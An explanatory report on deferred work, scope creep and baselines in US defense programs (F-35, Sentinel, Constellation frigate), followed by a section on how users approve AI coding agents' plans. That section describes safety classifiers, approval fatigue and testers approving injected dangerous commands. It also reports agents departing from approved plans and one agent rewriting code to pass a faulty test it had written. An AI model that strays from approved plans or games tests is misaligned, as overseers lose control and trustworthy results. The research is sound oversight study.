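Later tests had to wait for the software. The testers plan to evaluate 30R08 both in flight and in a simulator, but formal approval of the simulator for this was not due until early fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. That was three and a half years after the program had originally planned to have the software in service.

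The test office criticizes the program for failing to deliver on its agile development framework, which was meant to add improvements in small, frequent steps. Short cycles make unfinished work easier to notice, but a team can still carry it into the next cycle.

#### New aircraft with fewer functions

Block 4 also depends on new computers, memory and displays, known together as Technology Refresh 3. The upgrade was originally due in April 2023, according to Defense One. The Pentagon stopped accepting new aircraft for a year because of software problems, and Lockheed stored finished aircraft.

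The program office, the military services and Lockheed then agreed on a truncated version of the software. To make the new computers more stable, the program disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed had delivered 158 aircraft with the new equipment, but none of those delivered to the US services was ready for combat. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Government Accountability Office warns Lockheed Martin’s F-35 Block 4 upgrades face delays*, the company planned to deliver combat-ready aircraft in 2026, three years late.

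A count of aircraft delivered would again be misleading, since all 158 aircraft counted as deliveries but still needed work. The customers knew this, though, and chose to take aircraft that could fly but were not yet ready for combat rather than leave them in storage.

#### The 2024 review and the new plan

In March 2024 the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35. It also directed the program to manage Block 4 as a major subprogram, DOT&E reported that year. This replaced an arrangement for continuously developing and delivering new capabilities. A review the same year found that many features would not reach the fleet before the mid-2030s.

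The program then reduced Block 4 to capabilities that did not need a planned engine upgrade and that it could deliver by 2031 at the earliest. It put off until at least 2033 those that needed the upgrade, and dropped some others that the services no longer needed. Air Force Times' *Pentagon cuts back F-35 upgrades to slow schedule slips* (2025) reports that officials admitted the new plan does not meet Block 4's original intent but considered it achievable.

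This deferral was open, in that the customer's officials made the decision and explained it to GAO, but it was also incomplete. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the program office could not yet tell GAO exactly which technologies Block 4 would contain, and that the cost would remain unknown until the office finished a new estimate. The program expected to decide in the fall of 2025 which of the 66 capabilities would remain.

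An approved deferral is much more useful when it lists each item with its new date and funding. Otherwise the customer agrees to late work without knowing how much there is. The F-35's cyber tests are a small example of a clearer record. The test plan for fiscal year 2025 included nine, but the testers carried out three and moved the other six to 2026, mainly because the team had lost people. Anyone can add those six to the tests already planned for 2026 and consider whether a smaller team can do them all.

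The deferrals before 2024 are harder to classify. They were not secret, because GAO and the test office had published warnings about Block 4 for years. But the review concluded that many features would arrive in the mid-2030s, which suggests that the official plan had kept earlier dates for them until somebody re-estimated the whole package. For planning purposes, that is close to an unseen bow wave, because managers were still making decisions from the old dates.

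Deferring work can sometimes help a program. In its 2026 assessment, GAO recommends moving immature technologies out of a program so that the essential parts can arrive sooner, and reports that leading companies do this. The F-35 program eventually did something similar with the engine-dependent capabilities. Separating them before 2024 would probably have helped more, because developers could still have spent the time on other features.

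### The Nunn-McCurdy law and the Sentinel missile

The Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III, a land-based nuclear missile that is about 50 years old. Its main trouble was a large block of distant work that the Air Force had planned on the assumption that it could reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, including the silos. Hadley (2026) explains in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that later analysis showed much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. Officials blame this construction work, not the missile, for the program's problems.

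The assumption mattered because of the scale of the work. According to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), the Minuteman system has more than 600 facilities in five states, and the Air Force has to replace all of them. GAO lists an integrated master schedule, which links every part of the program, among the things the Air Force still needs to develop to correct the deficiencies behind the cost growth. Without those links, planners can't easily tell how a change to the silos will affect the rest of the program.

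#### What the law requires

The Nunn-McCurdy law dates from the early 1980s and applies to major defense programs. It tests the cost per unit, which is the program's total cost divided by the number of missiles, ships or aircraft it will buy. At the time of the Sentinel breach, the thresholds were:

| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
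| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% |

The comparison with the original baseline prevents a program from avoiding the law by adopting a new baseline every time its costs rise. Four successive increases of 11 percent, each followed by a new baseline, would all stay below 15 percent of the current figure but together would amount to 52 percent of the original one.

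After a significant breach, the department has to notify Congress. After a critical breach, it has to cancel the program unless it certifies that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would be adequate, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the program deserves priority over the programs that will lose funding to it, and that its managers can control further cost growth. If the program survives, the department has to restructure it and withdraw its most recent milestone approval.

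Unit cost can rise without any inefficiency. Suppose a program spends 400 units of money on development and 6 on each of 100 missiles, for a total of 1,000, or 10 per missile. If the customer cuts the order to 70, the total falls to 820, but the cost per missile rises 17 percent to 11.7, which counts as a significant breach.

The law is also poor at detecting deferred work. A program that delivers the planned number of aircraft with half their new functions missing has the same unit cost as one that spends the same money and delivers them complete. Dropping a function may even reduce the unit cost. Nunn-McCurdy can therefore detect a bow wave only after someone updates the cost estimate to include the remaining work.

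#### The 2024 breach

In September 2020, Sentinel received Milestone B approval, which allows a program to begin full development. The Air Force notified Congress of the breach in January 2024. The department finished its review that July. It put the cost at $140.9 billion and expected initial capability several years later than the original 2029 date, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*. The under secretary for acquisition certified that the program should continue, withdrew the Milestone B approval and ordered a restructuring.

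Withdrawing the approval also removed the program's official baselines. These are the government's targets for the cost, schedule and performance of the whole program, while the baselines in earned-value reports belong to individual contracts. An over target baseline on a contract needs the contracting officer's approval, but a program that has had a critical breach needs a new decision from the department's leadership. The contractor can keep working in the meantime, but the public has no approved schedule for judging whether the program is late.

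#### The new baseline in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, Sentinel had gone 29 months without an approved program baseline. In February the U.S. Air Force promised in *Delivering deterrence* that it would make a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year and reach an initial capability in the early 2030s. On 5 December Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the decision was close. During the preparations, Aviation Week had reported in *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* that new cost figures were not yet ready.

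The plan has changed substantially since 2020. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to build new silos and said it would mostly use its own land. It now intends to replace all 450 active silos. In October 2026 it disclosed that up to 120 of the new silos, just over a quarter, might need land it doesn't own, and it began a supplement to its 2023 environmental review.

If the department approves the new baseline by the end of December, it will probably do so before that supplement is complete and before the Air Force knows exactly where it can build. The construction work that undid the last baseline would then still be one of the less certain parts of the new one. This may be unavoidable on a program with many years left, and it is a good reason to give the construction estimate a wide range.

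General Dale White, who oversees Sentinel, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the restructuring had "not lowered the bar" or added risk. GAO was more cautious in February, reporting that the Air Force was reevaluating the system's requirements to limit costs, that the software design was unfinished, and that the contractor was replanning its software deliveries. Outsiders will be able to judge whether White is right if the department publishes both the old and new requirements.

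A new baseline would reset the schedule used to measure delays, so the program would count as on time again. GAO puts the first flight in March 2028, about four years later than the original estimate, while the Air Force expects it in 2027. Either date could count as on time against a 2026 baseline. The original delay would still have consequences, because the Air Force may have to operate the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than it had planned.

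### Plans built on milestones

Some planners avoid constantly re-dating tasks by leaving them out of the long-range plan. In *Bridging the Gap Between Agility and Planning*, Miranda (2023) describes a method for software projects that combines a fixed list of milestones with short cycles of detailed planning. Each milestone is a state the project has to reach, such as "design concept approved". The plan does not specify whether the team gets there with sketches, a prototype or a slide presentation.

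Each milestone has a block of time and effort in which the team must do all the related work. Miranda calls this block a work package, though it is closer to a planning package in defense terms. The team prepares the next one to three cycles of work in more detail and breaks items into tasks only when a cycle begins. A milestone is hard if missing its date would destroy most of its value, as with the start of a holiday shopping season, and soft if the date is only a result of the planning.

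The list stays fairly stable because it doesn't specify when tasks start, how long they take or who does them. If a developer falls ill or a test takes three days longer than expected, a milestone plan may need no changes, while a conventional schedule needs new dates for many tasks.

In *Visual Milestone Planning in a hybrid development context*, Miranda (2026) uses the example of an online shop that four developers are building for a small book publisher. The customer lists the features of the first two releases but won't know what it wants in the third until the public has tried an early version. The planners reserve 450 hours for the third release. Once they learn what it should contain, they must fit the work into those hours or revise the plan. If the work would take 600 hours, for example, the customer has to give up 150 hours of it or agree to a later date or a larger budget.

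Defense rules would not allow a package with so little defined scope, but the limit serves a similar purpose. The team can't simply move the extra 150 hours into a later release, because the list of work is closed and the customer's representative has to approve any change to what the team has promised.

The plan's stability can also be a weakness, because a milestone three months away keeps its date whether the team is ahead of schedule or far behind, as the delivery dates in GAO's assessment did. When a plan has fewer dates, people also have to admit to delays less often.

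A team can also reach a milestone in name only, so a milestone gives little protection against a bow wave unless it has a written test of completion. Miranda's first release has a list of features, so a version without the checkout page would fail. The third has only a purpose and a budget, so almost anything the team finishes by 10 March could pass as "Release 3". The F-35 program delivered software version 30R07 on time but with capabilities missing, which is easier to see because the test office kept the original list.

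Miranda's example explains how to build such a plan but can't show whether projects that use one finish closer to their planned dates. Two features of the method would still have helped in the audited programs. The milestone table lists the planned date and the current forecast in separate columns, so a new forecast doesn't replace the planned date. At project reviews, the people paying for the work decide whether to continue, change the priorities or stop, so they can regularly ask what the team has postponed.

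## Definitions, change records and surveys: added detail versus added scope

A written list of what a release must contain makes missing work easy to spot, and a team needs the same list to recognize work that nobody agreed to. Rolling-wave planning makes such unapproved work harder to recognize, because planners add tasks in every round and most of them are legitimate. If a planning package becomes thirty-one tasks and one of them belongs to no approved requirement, it looks much like the other thirty.

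### Two definitions and a test

In PMI's terms, progressive elaboration adds detail to a plan, while scope creep adds work without adjusting time, cost or resources. A single planning meeting can produce both. A third possibility is an approved change, in which the customer expands the scope and adjusts the time and money to match.

Elaboration can easily add either detail or scope. PMI's wiki page *Progressive Elaboration* recommends prototypes, which users try out and comment on before the team revises them. A user's comment may clarify what the customer originally asked for, or it may be a request for something else.

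Three questions help to tell detail from scope:

1. Does the new detail trace to scope that the customer has already approved?
2. Does it fit the budget and dates held for that scope?
3. Does it change what the customer will accept at the end?

The first and third questions are about scope, while the second is about whether somebody needs more time or money. Needing more doesn't prove scope creep, since the 300-hour planning package that turned out to need 340 hours may simply have had a low estimate. A team can also expand the scope within its budget, for example by finishing early and spending its last 20 hours on a feature nobody ordered. Defense contractors can always answer the second question, because their rules tie every planning package's budget to its scope.

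Suppose a contractor is building a website for a clinic. The contract says that patients must be able to book, change and cancel appointments online, and that the site must work with the clinic's existing records system. Three pieces of new detail come up during planning:

| New detail | Hours held | Hours needed | Traces to approved scope? | Changes what the clinic accepts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
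| Cancellation: a confirmation screen, code to free the slot, and tests | 120 | 115 | Yes | No | Elaboration |
| Video consultations, which a doctor asked a developer to add | 0 | 90 | No | Yes | Creep, unless the clinic approves and funds it |
| Connection to the records system | 80 | 40 or 400 | Yes, on either reading | The contract has no test for it | Unclear |

The contractor could meet the third requirement with a nightly file that copies appointments across, which would take 40 hours to build, or with a live link that updates both systems at once, which would take 400. The 80-hour budget suggests that the planners had the nightly file in mind, but a contractor who promised a live link and underbid to win the job might have budgeted the same 80 hours.

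Other parts of the contract may help. If the clinic's receptionists also book appointments in the records system, and the contract promises that the website will never offer a slot that is already taken, a nightly file could not meet that promise. The live link would then be part of the original scope, and the contractor's estimate would have been wrong. If nothing else in the contract is relevant, the three questions can't settle whether the link is added detail or added scope.

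### What contract records measure

Defense contracts leave a better record of added scope than most projects do, because the government has to modify the contract to add work. For technical work, it usually does this through an engineering change proposal. In *Likelihood and cost impact of engineering change requirements for DoD contracts* (2018), Ellis, White and colleagues tried to predict which contracts would have such a change and how much it would add to the cost. They drew a random sample from 5,927 usable contracts that matched the whole group on size, length and type. After removing eight very large contracts, they had 533.

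Of the 533 contracts, 93 (17 percent) had an engineering change. The average cost increase was 5.9 percent across all the contracts, or roughly a third across only those that had a change. Very small contracts lower the overall frequency of changes, since only one of the 171 contracts worth $100,000 or less had a change, compared with about one in four of the rest.

Larger contracts were more likely to have a change, but the increase was usually a smaller share of their cost. In Ellis and colleagues' formula, multiplying a contract's initial cost by 100 while keeping the same number of line items multiplies the median percentage increase by

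$$100^{-0.30} \approx 0.25.$$

In dollars, the increase would still be about 25 times as large. The model for predicting whether a change would happen did poorly. On contracts set aside for testing, it missed 33 of the 46 that had a change and wrongly predicted one for 23 others.

The 17 percent figure is also a poor guide to whole programs because, as Ellis and colleagues warn, many programs start a new contract instead of adding requirements to an old one. A program could double in scope this way without any engineering changes. Ellis and colleagues cite a 2008 GAO finding that 63 percent of major programs changed their requirements after system development began. Costs grew by an average of 72 percent in those programs, compared with 11 percent in the others. Changing requirements may not have caused all of this difference, since a program already in trouble has more reason to change them.

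A follow-up, Miller, White and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Investigation of Engineering Change Order Percentages in Defense Contracts*, covered only contracts that had technical changes:

| | Development | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 448 | 768 |
| Average change in cost | +16.3% | +8.8% |
| Median change in cost | +10.4% | +3.5% |
| Contracts on which changes raised the cost | 87% | 81% |

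These averages may be too low. Miller and colleagues excluded 498 contracts whose cost changed by more than 100 percent, to guard against errors and unrealistic baselines, but some of those may have been the worst cases of added scope. Development contracts of five years or more had about four times the odds of an increase of more than 10 percent. This is consistent with requirements going out of date, though long contracts may also be for harder work.

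Studies differ on what else matters. Ellis and colleagues found that only a contract's cost and its number of line items made a difference. Miller and colleagues found differences between development and production, between contract types and, in some comparisons, between services and products. In an earlier thesis, *Engineering Change Orders and their Impact on DoD Acquisition Contracts*, Cordell (2017) found a different set of factors, including drones, the Navy and two types of contract. The rough size of the changes is therefore more useful to a planner than any of these lists of causes.

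Cost estimators have traditionally allowed 10 percent for engineering changes in development and 5 percent in production, but Miller and colleagues suggest 14 and 6 percent. This allowance is the government's money for changes to the contract, not the contractor's management reserve.

None of these studies measures scope creep, which is work added without a contract modification. A modification has a price and an approver, so it belongs to the third category, approved change. The records also include changes that added no scope. Miller and colleagues give the correction of a design error as a typical scope change, but correcting a radar so that it meets the range the contract always required gives the customer nothing beyond the original contract. Some unknown part of the 16.3 percent therefore paid for what the government had already ordered.

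### What surveys and requirement counts measure

In PMI's 2018 *Pulse of the Profession* survey, respondents reported scope creep or uncontrolled changes on 52 percent of recently completed projects, up from 43 percent five years earlier. These answers depend on what each respondent counts as creep. The contractor's manager might report the clinic website's live link as creep, while the clinic's manager might call it a requirement the contractor had underestimated. A count of projects also gives a two-hour addition the same weight as one that doubled the budget. The survey is decent evidence that managers often feel they have lost control of scope, but it doesn't measure how much work they added, and the rise could partly reflect a change in how people use the term.

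Researchers who study changing software requirements often count how many requirements a team adds, deletes or alters. These counts don't rely on opinion, but they too mix added detail with added scope. If a project starts with 100 requirements and the team splits ten of them into three each, the total rises 20 percent to 120, although the customer will get the same product. Agile teams split requirements this way in every short cycle as they refine their list of upcoming work. It would be better to count the conditions a product must meet to pass its acceptance tests, if the customer wrote those tests early enough.

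### The Constellation frigate

The US Navy's Constellation-class frigate is a useful case because auditors followed its design closely and people still disagree about whether added requirements ruined it. To reduce risk, the Navy modified an existing Italian-French warship, the FREMM. In April 2020 it awarded a contract for up to ten ships to Fincantieri Marinette Marine, a shipbuilder in Wisconsin. The first ship was due in April 2026.

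#### Late detail

GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) describes 511 design documents that the Navy used to apply its specifications to the ship. Construction began in August 2022, but by February 2024 the Navy had approved only 168 of them. By September 2023, the shipbuilder had finished 3.6 percent of the first ship, compared with the 35.5 percent planned.

The number of "priority" documents grew from 47 in July 2022 to 70 in October 2023, which looks like added scope. Program officials told GAO that this was not new design work and that they were concentrating on the open documents that construction needed most. This is their own account, but it is plausible because an existing document can become a priority.

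Most of this was elaboration that came too late, judging by the three questions. The documents could be traced to the original contract and didn't change what the Navy would accept, but the work no longer fit the schedule.

The Navy's measure of design progress obscured the delay. The Navy counted a document as at least half complete once the shipbuilder submitted it, though some had no design content. By this measure, the functional design, which settles the ship's structure and routes its main systems, was 92 percent complete in August 2023. Under a stricter measure the Navy adopted later, it was 70 percent complete in December 2024.

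The case also suggests a limit to rolling-wave planning. According to GAO, leading commercial shipbuilders finish the functional design of the whole ship before they build any of it, and complete the detail design of each block before starting that block. Pipes, cables and ventilation run through many blocks, so engineers can't safely settle them one block at a time. Only the detail design can be planned in waves. On the frigate, construction got ahead of both the functional and the detail design.

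#### Added requirements

Critics tend to blame changes to the design. Breaking Defense quotes Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, as saying that design changes under the Biden administration "derailed the contractor". The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026), a briefing for Congress, gives a press source's figures for the share of the design in common with the FREMM, which was about 85 percent at one point and under 15 percent later.

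But commonality compares the ship with the Italian-French ship, not with the contract. If the contract already required the Navy's standards for surviving damage, meeting them added no scope, however different the ship became. The Navy told the Congressional Research Service that the shipbuilder had proposed the main differences before the contract award, so at least those differences were in the original scope.

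The government later added or changed some things. By November 2024 the shipbuilder had submitted five requests for extra payment, which officials linked to government change orders and major departures from the FREMM design. The Navy has not released the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the trouble came from new requirements.

Some disagreements about whether a change adds detail or scope may have no clear answer. In July 2022 the shipbuilder was responding to more than 170 critical comments from the Navy on one of the 26 documents supporting the structural design. A reviewer who asks for a thicker bulkhead may be enforcing a standard in the contract or expressing a new preference, and the shipbuilder has to do the work either way. GAO doesn't sort the comments this way.

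The ship's weight is another mixed case. By October 2024 it had grown by 759 metric tons, nearly 13 percent, partly because planners had underestimated what it would take to apply Navy requirements to a foreign design. The extra weight resulted from the original scope and became visible as engineers added detail. In April 2024, however, the Navy was considering lowering the speed requirement to compensate. Lowering it would be a change of scope because it would change what the Navy accepts, even though the ship would be less capable.

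Late design is the better-documented cause of the delay in the public evidence. Added requirements probably made the delay worse, but nobody outside the program can calculate by how much.

#### What became of the program

On 25 November 2025 the U.S. Navy canceled four of the six frigates it had ordered. Under the terms it negotiated, the shipbuilder would continue with the first two. Navy Secretary John Phelan said the frigate cost 80 percent as much as a destroyer but provided 60 percent of the capability. His explanation did not address the causes of the delay.

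The Navy exercised contract options worth more than $3.4 billion for the six ships before their functional design was complete, according to *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, GAO's April testimony to Congress (Oakley, 2026). The design was still only 87 percent complete in September 2025, three years into construction. Navy officials told GAO that the two remaining ships were under review and that the Navy was assessing what capability, if any, they would provide. Sandboxx's *The Navy may never build any Constellation-class frigates* reports that the Navy might cut those two as well, citing GAO's July 2026 assessment. By late September, the shipbuilder was seeking new frigate work from the Navy, according to *Shipbuilder Behind Failed Constellation Class Wants Back Into The U.S. Navy Frigate* (Trevithick, 2026).

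The Navy plans to base the replacement, the FF(X), on a Coast Guard cutter and to launch the first by 2028. In December 2025 a senior official said the cutter's design would need little adaptation. The following month, Defense Daily's *FF(X) Needs Five “Significant” Capability Adds, Navy Starts From Scrapped 11th NSC* reported that the Navy had identified five areas where adding capabilities would require design studies. If the Navy decides on those additions before it fixes the budget and delivery dates, later work on them will be elaboration. Any additions after that will be new scope, for which the Navy will have to find more time and money.

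### When the original scope is vague

The three questions work badly on the clinic's records system and on some of the Navy's comments because the original wording allows more than one reading. One could object that the distinction between detail and scope then no longer holds, because a customer can claim to have meant almost any addition all along, and a contractor can call almost any inconvenient requirement extra.

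The usual reply is that a named approver decides the matter and a written baseline records the decision. Before work starts on the clinic's records system, the contractor writes down both readings, with the cost and an acceptance test for each, and the approver chooses one. If the approver chooses the live link, the package needs another 320 hours, or the clinic has to give up something else. The contractor then puts the chosen wording and its test into the baseline. If somebody later asks for a link to the billing system too, that is clearly added scope, because the new wording doesn't cover it.

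This reply works for planning, because the team knows what to build and the next dispute starts from a clearer text. But the decision doesn't establish what the original words meant or who should pay for the 320 hours. An approver who works for the customer has an obvious reason to decide that the original scope included the more expensive work. The contractor therefore needs a separate way to contest the cost, as the frigate's builder did with its requests for extra payment.

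Timing also matters, because a decision that takes a meeting before the work starts may also require tearing out finished work if it is made halfway through. The Navy and its shipbuilder were still settling the frigate's design documents while the yard was cutting steel.

Decisions that are reasonable individually can also add up to too much extra work. If an approver settles twenty vague requirements and each decision adds 2 percent to the original amount of work, the project grows by 40 percent, although nobody approved an increase of that size. The approver needs a running total measured against the first baseline, like the one the Nunn-McCurdy law requires for unit costs.

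Some customers, like the book publisher in Miranda's example, can't describe the scope at all yet, so they have to rely mostly on the second question. The fixed allowance of hours protects the publisher against a growing bill, but the publisher has given up the right to insist on any particular feature.

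## Experiments and usage records: people approving the plans of AI agents

A named approver must read a plan closely enough to notice a vague requirement before settling it. Earned-value records don't show whether approvers read that closely. But users of AI agents now routinely approve plans, and researchers have tested some of these users by giving them plans known to be faulty. An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its plans usually cover minutes or hours of work, so the results are better evidence of how people review plans than of how far ahead to plan.

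### What the user approves

Coding agents have the most developed approval features. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it can read files and run commands to explore a project but normally can't edit the source code. It then presents a written plan, which the user can edit, send back with comments or approve. When approving the plan, the user also chooses how closely to supervise the work. One option lets the user review each edit. The other usually starts "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions in the user's place.

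The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, affect systems it doesn't recognize, or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. An action that departs from the approved plan could presumably pass if it is harmless and still serves the request. Approval ends plan mode, and a user who wants a new plan has to turn the mode back on. The agent may stop and ask before it changes direction, but the approval feature doesn't appear to require this.

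Google's coding agent, Jules, also shows its steps and assumptions before it writes any code. The user can comment in a chat box at any time, and Jules updates the plan if necessary. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if the user leaves the page without deciding, Jules eventually approves the plan on a timer, so a plan may be approved without anyone having read it.

Google added a second agent to criticize and refine plans that no person has to approve. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5 percent reduction in task failures but does not give the original failure rate. A hypothetical 40 failures per 100 tasks would fall to about 36 if the reduction is relative, or to about 30 if it is in percentage points.

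OpenAI's agent, Codex, also has a plan mode, which OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends for gathering context and asking the user questions before work starts. In a January 2026 change note preserved in a copy of the Codex source code, OpenAI (2026) describes an extra checkpoint where the user approves a summary of three to five points before Codex drafts the full plan. This is progressive elaboration of the plan, but both approvals come before any work is done. OpenAI may have changed the feature since. Once work begins, a separate policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask, and a sandbox described in OpenAI's *Codex* documentation limits which files it can touch.

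In all three products, the user typically approves the whole plan once. Any later approvals are for individual actions that might do damage, such as deleting files, not for the next stage of the plan. Plannotator, an open-source tool for reviewing agents' plans, advises users to treat a plan that changes after approval as a new proposal, compare it with the old one and decide again whether to approve it. This is similar to the baseline control that defense contractors practice, but it works only if the agent presents the changed plan.

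*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft prototype in which the user and the agent edit a plan together, and the interface then counts the completed steps. Its designers hypothesize three benefits: users can contribute what they know about the task, they may plan better than the agent, and they can watch the work less closely afterwards. Watching less closely is safe only if users notice mistakes in the plan and the agent then follows it.

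### Whether people notice a faulty plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most informative experiment so far, in which 248 online participants completed six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Three of the agent's initial plans were good and three had flaws. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, a second could check and correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

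| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan (group with no control) | Correct result: no control | Edit plan only | Check actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Good | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
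| Flight booking | Good | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Participants trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the good ones. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans' clear, logical structure made them look right. But they scored trust as misplaced whenever a plan fell short of their standard, which is a little harsh. The flawed credit card plan still produced the right result 78 percent of the time, so it was reasonable to trust it, while the plan for Japan met the standard but nearly always failed.

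The currency task is a fairer test because its plan could not work. The user wanted two transactions, the plan put both into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, but 89 percent of the group with no control trusted the plan. Even among participants who could both edit the plan and check the actions, only 13 percent got the right result. The flaw was partly a quirk of the software, so people might be better at spotting a mistake they could recognize from everyday life, such as a flight on the wrong day.

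In the alarm task, some participants also made a good plan worse by editing it, and correct results fell from 95 percent when participants had no control to 75 percent when they could only edit the plan. Across all the tasks, the four groups' averages ranged from 47 to 56 percent, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants who took part in planning or execution reported more mental effort and less confidence.

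For the Japan trip, the agent had a good plan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only participants who checked its actions had a chance to correct the choice. In the experiment as a whole, 235 of the 717 tasks with a high-quality plan still ended with a wrong result. Nearly all of these failures occurred because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Those errors arose after the plan was written, so nobody could have found them by reviewing it.

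#### Length and detail

The experiment can't show whether people miss more mistakes in long plans than in short ones, because everyone began each task with the same plan and any effect of detail is mixed with the effect of the task. Some participants thought the plans were too detailed, and one admitted leaving most of them alone because "they looked fine". OpenAI's *Prompting* advises users to divide complex work because smaller tasks are easier to review. This is sensible, but OpenAI offers no measurements to support it.

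Better editing tools might reduce the effort. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an interface that lets a user select part of a plan and have the agent rewrite only that part, so the user doesn't need to check the rest again. (The lead author is Zeyu He, not Gaole He from the earlier experiment.) They tested it with 13 volunteers at an industrial research laboratory who used language models daily and tended to check the output. The sample is large enough to reveal how people work with such a tool, but too small to establish how often they miss mistakes.

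### Attention over many approvals

Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The gap doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans. Most permission requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, and users may reject a sound plan because they want to refine it or have changed their minds. Those who turn on plan mode have also often chosen to review a plan. The 39 percent rate shows that these users don't treat plan approval as a formality, but not how many faulty plans they catch.

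Anthropic has a better test of how people approve single actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused.

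The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the people who get through 50 requests in a session may also be those who click fastest. To rule that out, the vendor would have had to randomize when each tester saw the dangerous command.

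The testers had less to lose than most users because they weren't working on their own code. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a comparison that favored its new feature. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, accepts that approval fatigue is real but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. The low human score is easier to believe than the exact gap between people and the classifier.

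#### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines ordinary use. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

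Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users approve each action in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may come from how objections are counted. A user who has to approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, whereas a user who has turned the requests off has to interrupt. Interruptions can therefore increase without anyone supervising more closely.

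The experienced group also used the agent unusually often. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of them may have trusted the agent from the start. Following the same people over time would separate the effect of experience from the habits of very heavy users.

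Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32 percent of interruptions, stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and changed the requirements partway through in 5 percent. Anthropic had its own model classify the reasons, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the conversations by hand.

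People seem to supervise difficult work less closely than easy work. In requests that reached Anthropic's models through other companies' software, 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to the difficulty of approving each step as the number of steps grows.

These records come from a period when users had to turn on automatic approval themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. A rise in automatic approval after that date is weak evidence of growing trust, because many users will have kept the default.

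### Whether agents keep to the plan

Carefully reviewing a plan does little good if the agent then does something else. Researchers have more directly measured whether agents follow plans than how carefully people review them, though mostly with plans that no user had approved.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analyzed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and check the fix. The researchers scored each run on the share of phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and how far it avoided phases outside the plan. The overall score is the cube root of the product. If an agent finds the code, changes it and submits the result without any tests, its score is

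$$(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63.$$

This agent scored 0.63 even though it skipped half the plan, including the only phase that would have shown the user whether the fix worked.

How well the agent kept to the plan depended on its model. One model usually included all four phases but added others, while another often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem looked easy. Compliance fell by an average of 13 percent on a harder set of bugs. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps increased the number of successful fixes with all four models, which suggests that the plan loses influence as the record of the work grows. All four are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the rates are probably out of date.

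Departing from the plan was sometimes the right choice. In some of the runs that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent followed the plan's instructions to reproduce the bug, wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the code to pass it. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. They also found that an incomplete plan could lead to worse results than no plan. With one model, however, much of the harm came from badly formed commands that the software couldn't run, so the size of that effect is weak evidence about planning.

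#### Plans the agent wrote itself

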